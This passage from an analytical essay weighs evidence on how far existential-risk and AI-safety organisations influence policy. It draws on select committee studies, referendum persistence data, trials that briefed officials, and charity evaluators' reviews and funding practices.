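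Existential-risk groups could take this as a reason to propose changes to things governments already produce. Two British cases fit, though they were picked after the event and are very weak evidence. The National Security Risk Assessment already existed when its time horizon was lengthened, while a Scottish commissioner for future generations would have been a new office, and Scotland has not appointed one. Some dangers may still need a new institution, even if governments rarely create one.

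### Committee recommendations

The parliamentary group cited research by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell as evidence that British governments implement about 40% of the recommendations of select committees, the groups of MPs that scrutinise government departments. According to a summary by the Nuffield Foundation, the study covered seven committees and included more than 50 interviews. Between 1997 and 2010, select committees probably made about 19,000 recommendations to central government.

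A success rate based on real recommendations is a better starting point than a guess, but it does not measure influence. There is no control group, and a committee may recommend what a department already intends to do. If, hypothetically, the government implements 40 of every 100 recommendations but would have done 25 of those things anyway, the committee changed 15. A research group that gave evidence to the committee could claim credit for only part of those 15.

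The average implementation rate of about 40% may not apply to a group asking for a major change. Only about 20% of the recommendations concerned the government's flagship policies, while around 40% belonged to a category that includes small policy changes. This second 40% is a separate figure from the share implemented.

Counting implemented recommendations can also understate the influence of select committees. In the Nuffield Foundation's *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'*, Benton says their most important effect is deterrence, because officials consider how a decision would look to a committee before they make it. If a department drops a bad policy for this reason, the count leaves it out. However, the researchers worked with House of Commons committee staff, who have an interest in hearing that committees matter.

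Publicity cannot replace either measure. Several committees became much better known in the 2010–15 parliament, but according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny*, it is less clear whether this increased their impact on government. The 40% figure is only a rough guide to the Lords committee on risk that the parliamentary group helped to bring about, because that committee was temporary and the figure comes from the Commons.

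### How long a policy lasts

A group that helps pass a law should also estimate how much longer the law will be in force as a result. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff did this for referendums in American states by tracing more than 800 policies that voters had passed or rejected since 1900 by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Whether a measure gets 49.9% or 50.1% of the vote is largely luck, so measures that narrowly failed can serve as a control group for those that narrowly passed. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

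A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed, many of which had passed on a later attempt. Advocates who estimate the value of their work often assume that a victory brings a policy forward by about five years. With a gap of at least 40 points throughout the century, a victory would add at least 40 years in force on average (0.4 × 100), or eight times as much.

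The same figures give a counterfactual share for winning the vote. Of the policies still in force a century after a narrow victory, about half would have been in force even after a narrow defeat. The counterfactual share is measured for the vote itself, and an organisation's share would be lower unless the policy would have lost without its campaign.

A policy can remain in force after it has stopped being useful. A rule that applies to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power could stay in force long after developers have found ways to build dangerous models with less. If the benefit of a policy shrinks by 10% a year, a constant 40-point gap over a century is worth only about four times the first year's benefit. The gap is larger in the early years, so the true figure would be somewhat higher, close to the old assumption of five. Forty years is a reasonable estimate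 for a ban on a practice that will always be bad, but it is probably a poor one for a technical rule about AI.

Freitas-Groff best explains the persistence by people losing interest after the vote, so that nobody reopens the question. Policies that attracted more public interest persisted less. This suggests that obscure measures, such as a change to how officials write a risk register, would last longer. AI is unlikely to become obscure soon, so laws about it may not last as long as a typical referendum result.

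How long a policy lasts also depends on how a government adopts it. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of acts of Congress and foreign referendums, although failed proposals in Congress seemed more likely to return in a weaker form. Executive orders are much less protected from reversal. Convergence Analysis advised on an AI reporting rule, and the executive order behind it lasted less than 15 months.

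Persistence also increases the harm a mistaken policy can do. If good laws typically outlive their campaigns by decades, bad ones do too, and most people will have stopped looking for their faults. Rozendal and colleagues worried that hasty AI policies would be hard to reverse, and the referendum data partly support that concern.

### From tax letters to nuclear treaties

These studies measure different decisions, made by different people, at different points between a report and a lasting policy.

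| Study | Sample | Outcome | Effect or rate | Step it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | About 7,300 US state legislators | Clicks, webinar registration and attendance | 28% more for facts and 34% more for stories than for the control email | An official looks at the material |
| Hjort and colleagues, first experiment | 764 Brazilian municipal officials | Beliefs about a programme | Moved towards the findings on average | An official changes her mind |
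| Hjort and colleagues, second experiment | 1,818 Brazilian mayors | Use of tax reminders 15–24 months later | 10.3 points higher for those who attended | A government adopts a measure |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | 73 trials in 30 US cities | Use of the tested message afterwards | 27% overall, 67% for existing letters, 12% for new ones | A government keeps a measure it has tested |
| Freitas-Groff | More than 800 close state referendums | Policy in force a century later | About 40 points higher after a narrow win | A policy lasts |

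Multiplying the results together would be a mistake, because an aide's click in Texas and a tax letter in Brazil are not steps in the same process. It is more sensible to check one estimate at a time, after considering how the decision in question differs from the one in the study.

Most of the differences suggest that existential-risk groups should expect less success. A Brazilian mayor could introduce reminders without asking another government, the letters cost little, and the municipality could expect more revenue. A treaty limiting nuclear weapons or advanced AI needs the consent of rivals, its burdens fall on current voters, and its main benefit is that a catastrophe does not happen. The mayors also valued large studies, and nobody can run a trial of treaties to see which prevent extinction. These experiments do not test how officials respond to the arguments, models and expert opinion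 that existential-risk groups have to offer instead.

There are also too few of the most important decision-makers for a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 32% to 42%, researchers would need about 360 people in each group, even if everyone invited attended. With the attendance rate in Brazil, the difference between the groups would be only 3.9 points, and researchers would need roughly 2,300 people in each. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they watch one another closely, so if a briefing changed one government's policy, the governments in the control group would soon react to it.

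Secrecy can also prevent researchers from measuring influence on policy. DellaVigna and colleagues could learn what had happened to all 73 messages because a city has little reason to hide its parking letters, but a defence ministry may refuse to say whether it has changed its plans for a nuclear crisis. Researchers could still choose at random whom to brief, but they would have no outcomes to compare.

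An average over many ordinary decisions also provides little evidence about the rare negotiation for which Dafoe wants experts to be ready. A briefing that has no effect in 99 ordinary years but a large effect in the hundredth would look useless in a two-year trial.

The measured effects are not necessarily an upper limit. About a third of Brazilian municipalities already sent reminders, which left less room for the session to make a difference. A minister who has never heard a serious briefing on engineered pandemics may have more to learn. Legislators in states with no AI laws showed greater interest, which is slight evidence for this. Persuading one minister can also have more effect on policy than persuading a hundred mayors.

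The finding about inertia is probably the safest to apply to existential-risk policy. The cities had already overcome the obstacles that usually stop a proposal, including cost, legal doubts and political opposition, yet they kept only 12% of the new messages. A proposal for a new international agency would face all of those obstacles and inertia. An organisation whose model gives such a proposal a 30% chance of adoption needs a specific reason for that estimate, such as a government that has already asked for a draft.

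Some earlier steps in this field involve enough decision-makers for a proper test. The United States has about 3,100 counties, and many of them publish emergency plans. ALLFED could randomly choose which county planners to brief on feeding people after a collapse in harvests. Two years later, someone who does not know which counties were briefed could read all the plans. If the briefed counties were no more likely than the others to mention food from new sources, ALLFED would have to lower its estimate of what briefings achieve.

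## Judgements by outside evaluators and funders

Few existential-risk organisations have tested their influence with a randomised trial, so donors mostly rely on judgement. In global health, donors can use GiveWell's estimates of what it costs various charities to save a life. For existential risk, they can draw on a few charity advisers, the decisions of large funders, and reviews by volunteers.

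### Why outsiders struggle

An outside evaluator starts with public documents, which may omit an organisation's most important work. An official who asks a think tank for private advice would probably not write again if it published her emails to prove its influence. Nuño Sempere left CLTR out of his 2021 review, *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, because he found too little about it online. He also asked ALLFED about its budget and staff numbers for 2020 and got no answer. The Center on Long-Term Risk was more open, with a published budget of $1.83 million for 2021 and the equivalent of 13.7 full-time staff.

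Judging the work also takes expertise. Sempere looked through the publications of the Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity researchers and decided he knew too little about the subject to assess them. A virologist could have assessed them better but might not know how a ministry chooses between proposals.

An evaluator who understood all the work would still need a common unit to compare the value of training an official with that of adding a clause to a treaty. Sempere mentions two possible units, the "quality-adjusted research project" and the "microtopia", which is a millionth of the value of an ideal long-term future. Research projects are easier to count, but a good one in one field may matter far more than a good one in another. Microtopias would account for that difference, but nobody can measure them.

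People in the field often have views about which groups are weak, but they seldom publish them. Sempere reported that some of his colleagues and collaborators, whom he didn't name, thought ALLFED was not particularly competent, and said he would like independent experts to check. Austin Chen runs Manifund, a website where donors fund mostly AI safety projects. In a discussion that Trazzi (2025) began with *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Chen said that impressions travel by word of mouth in such a tight-knit field, and that publishing criticism takes thick skin. Donors who aren't part of those conversations hear mostly praise, and organisations cannot respond to private criticism they don't know about.

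### Sempere's 2021 review

Sempere wanted to find out whether numerical evaluation could work for "longtermist" organisations, which aim to improve the distant future. For each of twelve organisations, he listed the questions that an estimate of its impact would have to answer, then tried to answer them. He did not produce comparable figures, because that would have required putting numbers on everything he was still unsure about and converting each kind of impact into a common unit.

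He told readers not to base real decisions on the review and disclosed his past error rates. He estimated that an earlier review of 24 grants contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones, and that a review of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three. At those rates, between one and four of his twelve verdicts in 2021 would be seriously wrong. Evaluators rarely publish their error rates, which are far more useful to donors than a general warning about uncertainty.

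Sempere's review of CSER relied on his personal judgement. A colleague had told him that something was "weird" there, so he skimmed the past research of everyone on its website and sorted the researchers by whether he thought they were working on valuable things. He counted about five as "aligned", four as uncertain and 14 as "unaligned or unproductive". By his standards, between 22% and 39% of the researchers were doing worthwhile work, which he thought was too low. Sempere reported that commenters called the assessment "almost unfairly subjective". He had labelled the section "unmitigated inside view" and invited readers to redo the count using their own values.

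The count is weak evidence even for a donor who shares the evaluator's values. It doesn't distinguish people who work hard on subjects he doesn't care about from people who produce little, and it doesn't measure influence on policy. Officials might consult a researcher whose papers bored him. He had also heard that something was wrong before he looked, which makes a problem easier to find.

Sempere spent more effort on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. He read seven pieces of testimony to Congress and a congressional commission, although one witness had described himself as working for OpenAI and another for the Centre for the Governance of AI. CSET's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had worried that it might draw attention to AI and so provoke premature regulation. Sempere could partly check this by reading the testimony, which he found careful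 and nuanced. He could not tell whether it had changed any policy.

Sempere looked to CSET's main funder, Open Philanthropy, to judge whether CSET was a better bet than the alternatives. Open Philanthropy had given $55 million to found CSET in 2019 and another $8 million in early 2021. Sempere thought it might know things he did not, and that the reasons for believing a policy will change are hard to communicate. Without the continued funding, he would still have guessed that CSET's work was valuable, but he would have been fairly unsure how it compared with the alternatives. A donor comparing CSET with other think tanks could therefore have got most of the answer by looking up Open Philanthropy's decision.

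Better evidence of CSET's influence came in October 2022, when the American government imposed export controls on China covering the machines that make advanced chips. CSET witnesses had recommended such controls, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, had by then worked in the Biden administration. Others had argued for the same controls, so CSET's share of the credit is unclear, and an evaluator in 2021 could not have assessed it because the controls did not yet exist. It is also unclear whether the controls made anyone safer. Sempere thought CSET's research on them seemed positive, but noted that it treated AI as a race between the United States and China.

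### Verdicts on the parliamentary group and CLTR

Sempere was much keener on the parliamentary group for future generations, mainly because it was cheap. It had spent roughly $40,000 on one full-time employee in 2020, and he said that if it found someone to hire, funding that person would be at the top of his list. He considered three risks. The group could put politicians off the subject by introducing it badly, its leaders might be unable to run a larger organisation, or it might discourage someone better from starting a similar group. The last worried him most, but he thought an early presence in Parliament was worth all three. His main hesitation was the group's closeness to CSER, so his verdict on CSER, which he had based on skimming its researchers' past work, also counted against the group.

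Founders Pledge gave a more confident recommendation, probably in 2023. Its *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* credits the group with "a concrete preliminary impact on UK policymaking". Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, does not evaluate individual charities. It says it had recommended the group on the basis of Founders Pledge's evaluation, so the two recommendations were not independent.

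| Subject | Founders Pledge | Giving What We Can | Position in December 2025, according to weeatquince |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords committee on risk | The group supported Martin Rees's successful call for it | The group created it | Led to some improvements; impact "medium (?)" together with the next row |
| Review of risk assessment | The government promised it after the group's paper | The paper "likely played a role" | Risk identification noticeably better, accountability little changed |
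| Scotland | The government committed itself to making public bodies consider the long term | The group's work led to a commitment to appoint a commissioner | No commissioner; impact cut from medium to low |
| Inquiry into long-term policymaking | To be published soon | Still in progress | Unpublished |

Most of Founders Pledge's statements were accurate when it made them, but its omissions matter more. It did not mention Brian and Hilton's acknowledgement that the government might have reviewed its risk assessment anyway. It said that the government had "since" publicly promised a review, but not that the government had promised one privately before the paper's launch. The claim about the Lords committee also became stronger as people repeated it. The group had helped to ask for the committee, but the House of Lords created it.

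Founders Pledge did not discuss how fragile the group was either. It listed new work on party manifestos, the private sector, emerging technology, Ukraine and the European Parliament, although by late 2022 the secretariat consisted of about one full-time person. When that person had to leave in early 2024, the group closed for more than a year and a half. An evaluator with no knowledge of existential risk could have asked who would take over if she became ill. weeatquince understands that Giving What We Can redirected donations meant for the group to its own Risks and Resilience Fund.

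Giving What We Can has since stopped recommending the group. Its stated reason is that it decided to rely only on evaluators it had examined itself, which is unrelated to the group's results.

CLTR has fared better so far. Founders Pledge recommended it in August 2023, two years after Sempere had found too little information to judge it. Part of its argument is that British policy is critical for reducing extreme risks, because the country has a lot of diplomatic and economic power and particular influence over emerging technology. This is a reason to work on British policy, but it does not show that CLTR influences it. As examples of CLTR bringing extreme risks into the mainstream, Founders Pledge cites evidence to a parliamentary committee, help with an Institute for Government report and newspaper articles, which are outputs rather than changes in policy. The longer horizon of the National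 Security Risk Assessment is stronger evidence, though Founders Pledge did not estimate how much CLTR contributed to that change.

Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also lists both groups, though it omits some recipients for confidentiality. An adviser whose members have already given money to an organisation has some incentive to judge it a good choice. Nobody has published a follow-up on CLTR as frank as Hilton's on the parliamentary group, so their different reputations may partly reflect how much each has disclosed.

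### Giving What We Can's review of a fund

Many donors give to a fund whose managers choose organisations for them. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, examined one of these, the Emerging Challenges Fund, for Giving What We Can. The fund makes grants to reduce global catastrophic risks and belongs to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

Longview gave Townsend access to private material, including its list of expert advisers. He had nearly complete access to its reasoning for several grants, and at least partial access for six others that it had made or investigated. Public information showed that one grantee had performed at least as well as Longview had forecast. This evidence is a much better check on a fund than its own description of its methods.

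Longview had removed some key considerations from the documents for confidentiality, including the calculation it used to set the size of one grant. Townsend saw only one grant that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then not made, so he learned little about how it rejects applicants. He could not publish details of individual grants, so his readers have to trust him as he had to trust Longview. He also had little specialist knowledge and only about ten researcher-days for each evaluator, including planning and meetings. For one technical grant, he could follow the argument and found no gaps, but he had to take most of its premises from Longview and its advisers.

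Townsend disclosed that his organisation, Giving What We Can, had started the fund in 2022 and written its public reports, and that both belonged to the same legal entity. He also found that Longview's internal documents almost always considered the case against a grant, while the public reports left it out. A donor who read only the reports would have thought the grants were safer than Longview did.

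The obvious alternative was the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, mostly on AI risk. Townsend thought its procedures had more room for improvement, but could not say which fund would do more good with an extra dollar. Giving What We Can recommended both and decided to split its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. An equal split is reasonable when an evaluator can't tell which option is better, but it is not evidence that the two are equally good. The project's original standard was that an evaluator should reliably find the most cost-effective opportunities. Reviewers had also objected to this standard because, taken literally, no evaluator could claim to meet it.

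### Following large funders

Donors who can't evaluate an organisation often check whether a large funder supports it. Sempere did this with CSET. This check is sensible if the funder has better information, but the funder's public explanation may be too short to test. Open Philanthropy explained its £4 million grant to CLTR mainly by describing the think tank and naming two focus areas the grant belonged to, AI and pandemics.

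Support also looks broader than it is when funders follow one another. Suppose a donor thinks an organisation has a 20% chance of being among the best in its field, and a funder is three times as likely to approve one of the best as any other. One approval raises the chance to 43%, and three independent approvals raise it to 87%. If the second and third funders simply copied the first, the chance should stay at 43%, but the donor usually can't tell whether they did. By June 2022 CLTR had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over a year before Founders Pledge recommended it. The two may have reached their views separately, but nothing public shows that they did.

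Sempere has become more critical of using other funders as a benchmark. In July 2026 he published *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026), an older study commissioned by SoGive, a British charity adviser. He argues that other funders make a poor benchmark because they have their own constraints and beliefs. If each waits for another to pay first, a good project may get nothing. He was especially doubtful of the Long-Term Future Fund, which he said tended to spend around an hour on each grant. Townsend had recommended that fund after reading about its procedures, while Sempere based his doubts partly on unpublished research, so a donor cannot easily settle the disagreement.

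A refusal is even harder to interpret than an approval. An organisation that is still asking the public for money may have failed to convince better-informed funders, or it may never have applied to them. Funders could clear this up by publishing their reasons, but Chen pointed out that Open Philanthropy and Longview have little incentive to, because they will have money either way and a published mistake could embarrass them.

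### The debate about a public evaluator

Larks, who writes under that username, published annual reviews from 2016 to 2021 and aimed to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. Each review, including *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, covered the research that various organisations had produced that year.

In one of the earlier reviews, Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science", and subjectively weighed each organisation's output against its spending. GCRI did well because it published a lot on a budget about a tenth the size of some others'. This comparison suits a group that mainly produces papers, but it would have given GCRI little credit for a year spent briefing officials in private.

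In July 2023, after Eevee (2023) asked *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Larks explained why the reviews had stopped. They had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work", and Larks could never tell how many people they helped. The organisations under review had the same difficulty in measuring their own influence. A few donors had said the reviews were useful, sometimes years later. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned them, but Larks heard about it only long afterwards and knew of nothing he had done as a result.

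Opponents of a public evaluator thought the comparisons would be meaningless. Stuart Buck argued that nobody will ever confirm the size of the risk or an organisation's effect on it, so anyone can justify any grant by adjusting the probabilities. Another commenter, CEvans, thought an evaluator could at best judge people's track records and the quality of their reasoning, and feared that a published ranking would spread one worldview or favour causes that are easier to measure. A third commenter, Jason, said evaluation works best for established charities with stable programmes, in slow-changing fields where good projects are short of money. He guessed that at least the top 20% of longtermist organisations would get funded anyway.

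Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of pandemics, replied that projects have earlier steps that give useful feedback. His team could test, for example, how well it identified known viruses in genetic data. CEvans accepted this but said that several guesses still separated a better detector from a lower risk of catastrophe. Both were right. A donor can use Kaufman's test to learn which of two detection projects works better, but not to decide whether to fund either one instead of CLTR.

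Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, thought rough numbers were better than none and gave two examples. He estimated that a campaign to regulate the training of powerful AI had a 4% chance of success, and guessed that the resulting law would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The campaign's expected benefit was therefore 400 "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in that chance. He estimated that a year's work by an average graduate of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, was worth about 1.6 microdooms, roughly 250 times less.

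Larsen called both estimates terrible. He said that if industry captured the new regulator, the law could be worth minus five points instead of plus one. The campaign's value would then fall from plus 400 microdooms to minus 2,000. So his calculation can't rank the campaign against the training programme, but it shows that the campaign's value depends almost entirely on whether the law would be good. A donor could ask someone who drafts regulations about that.

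Some of the obstacles had little to do with measurement. Ozzie Gooen said that a few funders supplied most of the money, whereas GiveWell serves many small donors. He also said that few capable people wanted the job. Emre Kaplan added that charity evaluators usually challenge an establishment, but effective altruists already ran this field and felt little need to challenge it. Larsen said he would love to fund an evaluator if he expected it to be done well. Joel Becker, who had taken early steps towards starting one, said that lack of interest from funders had held him back.

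Siebe Rozendal, who co-wrote Convergence Analysis's early article on strategy research, suggested an evaluator that would not rank organisations but could still give donors, future employees and the organisations themselves information they lacked. This seems the most promising version, because asking how an organisation covers for absent staff is useful whatever one believes about the distant future.

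### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* described an attempt to evaluate AI safety charities for Manifund, which took about 20 hours over a week. To narrow down more than 50 organisations, it separated "guarding" (checking that AI systems are safe before release) from "robustness" (making the systems themselves safer) and continued with only robustness. Because it classed policy advocacy as guarding, it left out most of the groups that try to influence governments.

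Of 13 robustness organisations, six were publicly asking for donations. The author was "pretty unsure" how to rank them and did not try. Often the only public information about an organisation was its own appeal, and sometimes that other funders had not funded it. The head of one advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had turned down said he did not know what criteria the funder used.

When Trazzi asked that September for estimates of how much $10 million would reduce the risk from AI, Michael Dickens replied that nobody could produce them with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before moving to Open Philanthropy, added that AI changes too fast. An organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election, while a study that GiveWell relies on can take eight years. Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, according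 to a member of its staff, but its advice is for people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, so ordinary donors don't see them.

Chen said Manifund would probably publish some rudimentary results. By April 2026 it had published one analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and had no others planned.

Sempere's July 2026 study includes a table of ten ways to estimate the value of work on existential risk. He recommends estimating intermediate results, such as useful papers or contacts with policymakers, and checking for projects that are obviously very good or very bad. He accepts expert intuition "in moderation" and rejects scoring by checklist, because an organisation with twice the points is not necessarily twice as valuable.

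Sempere calculated two limits for identifying the obvious cases. If the whole field spent all its money and thereby removed all existential risk, each reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point would cost about $5.4 million, and he thinks funders should be eager to support anything that cheap. For the upper limit, he imagined a project employing tens of millions of people for decades, which would cost about $3 billion for the same reduction. Anything more expensive looks grossly inefficient. The parliamentary group spent £101,500, or very roughly $135,000, over its two reporting periods, so it would have had to lower existential risk by about 1 in 400,000 to meet the $5.4 million standard. Nobody can say whether it did. The upper limit is more than 500 times the lower one, so most organisations probably fall between them. Sempere says he has since "lost the youthful innocence" to think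 such work worth the effort.

In *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, FutureSearch used its AI forecaster on 18 AI safety proposals that were open on 31 July 2026. For each, it forecast whether a named outsider would take a substantial public action by the end of 2028 that relied on the project's new work. Passing citations did not count. For one campaign group, a member of parliament had to sign its statement. For a group that builds testing tools, an AI company or government institute had to document using them in an official evaluation.

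The forecaster estimated the chance of success with no donation, a partial donation and the full amount. It had to separate the effect of the money from the evidence that a donation provides, because donors usually give to projects they already consider promising. For one journalism project, where success meant citations in two government proceedings, the estimates were 78% with nothing, 79% with $50,000 and 81% with $171,000. If these estimates are right, the full grant would raise the chance of success by three percentage points, at a cost of $5.7 million per additional success. A donor who saw only the 81% estimate might have thought the project an excellent one to fund.

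But three points is a small difference for any forecaster to detect, and no one can observe how the same project would have done with different funding. People can check only whether projects given about an 80% chance succeed about 80% of the time, and they will have to wait until 2029 to do so. FutureSearch, which sells the tool, did not contact the applicants, and it warned that the tool pays too little attention to red flags that barely affect the outcome. Still, the outcomes it forecasts have dates, involve decisions by outsiders and leave public records, which makes them better than most measures that organisations choose themselves.

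Founders Pledge made five AI grants in the first half of 2026, which it chose mainly by looking for gaps. It reasoned that regulators have the authority to test advanced AI models but not yet the means to do it well, and that the institutions meant to use the tests could be dismantled. A later reviewer could check whether any regulator used the tests these grants paid for.

### Remedies for funders

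A funder could pay independent experts to review an organisation. Sempere wanted this for ALLFED, and The Unjournal's 2023 reviews of ALLFED's cost-effectiveness paper partly provided it, but reviewing a paper does not show whether any government listens to the organisation. The reviewers should therefore include former officials as well as scientists, preferably people whose salaries don't come from the same few funders.

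*‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* proposed that Manifund seek franker opinions by verifying experts' identities but letting them comment anonymously, with one-click options such as "Right idea, wrong team". Anonymity also protects rivals who want the money for themselves. Manifund could reduce the risk of biased comments by showing whether a commenter competes with the applicant for funding, and by letting the applicant reply.

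Experts can judge the quality of advice, but only private records and the officials who received it can show what happened to it. Townsend's review shows that an organisation will sometimes open its files to someone who promises discretion. The evaluator should choose what to inspect. Suppose a think tank claims to have influenced 50 decisions and has exaggerated ten of those claims. If the evaluator picks ten claims at random and asks the officials involved, she has about a 92% chance of finding at least one exaggeration, provided they answer frankly. If the think tank picks the ten, she may find none. She could publish the number of claims the officials confirmed without naming anyone. She should also ask for a list of failed attempts to influence policy, which almost no organisation publishes.

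In a pilot, SoGive gave £223,000 to six projects after evaluating them in detail. It concluded that the extra time spent on evaluation had not added much value, and planned a lighter process for the next round.

Some funders prefer to give a small grant quickly and reassess later. Sempere expected a few new organisations to be extremely valuable and most to disappoint, and guessed that about two years would be enough to tell which were promising. He suggested funding many new organisations and then dropping most of them.

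Two years may be too short a period for judging policy work. A funder reviewing the parliamentary group in March 2020, after its first 12 months under Hilton and Baylon, would have found no policy success. A review in March 2021 would have found the group near its peak, just as the government promised to review its own risk assessment, but the group closed within three years.

A strict rule also drops good organisations that have been unlucky. Suppose 10 of 100 new groups are excellent. An excellent group has a 40% chance of a visible policy success within two years, and an ordinary one has a 10% chance. If the funder keeps only the groups with a success, it keeps nine ordinary groups and four excellent ones, and drops the other six excellent ones. Also judging groups on earlier steps, such as whether officials came back for more advice, would probably mean dropping fewer excellent ones.

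Manifund gives individual experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to distribute. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes its best-known success, a grant of $143,000 in August 2023 that got Timaeus, a technical AI safety group, started. Timaeus later merged with another organisation and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Successes like this can prove the programme's value only if Manifund also counts the failures and estimates what would have happened without the programme, but Manifund suggests that a few successes are enough. Open Philanthropy funded Timaeus only several months after Manifund did, and Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* claims that the early money let the group start months sooner. An earlier start may be valuable, but it is much less than creating a $160 million organisation. The same article usefully reviews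 some grants that turned out to be poor fits.

The evaluation method also depends on who awards the grants. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* complains that Manifund's chosen experts vary greatly in quality, that many of the best seem inactive, and that applicants get no figures on how hard it is to win a grant.

Funders could also pay for work after seeing its results. In 2023, Chen offered Larks a retroactive bounty for the old reviews or a commission for new ones, but according to Trazzi the series never resumed. Manifund has experimented with "impact markets", in which investors pay for a project at the start and a funder buys them out later if it did well. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) predicts that shares in Anthropic and OpenAI will soon provide billions of dollars for AI safety. If so, there will be many new donors who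 have no contacts in the field, and paying for results would let them wait for evidence.

If funders paid only for successes, investors would have to take the risk, because small policy groups have salaries to pay and could not wait for the money. If a project like the parliamentary group cost £101,500 and had a 20% chance of success, investors would need at least £507,500 for a success to break even on average. Investors also lose no more than their stake if a project does harm. Suppose a campaign is equally likely to produce £1 million of benefit or £2 million of damage. It is harmful on average, but an investor who can sell the success for up to £1 million and owes nothing for the damage will still want to back it. To avoid encouraging such investments, a funder would have to refuse to buy the success if the campaign had been reckless from the start.

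The funder also has to choose when to pay. If it had paid for the Scottish plans in 2021, it would have relied on scores that Hilton later cut. It could instead pay part of the price when a government makes a promise, and the rest five years later if the government has kept it.
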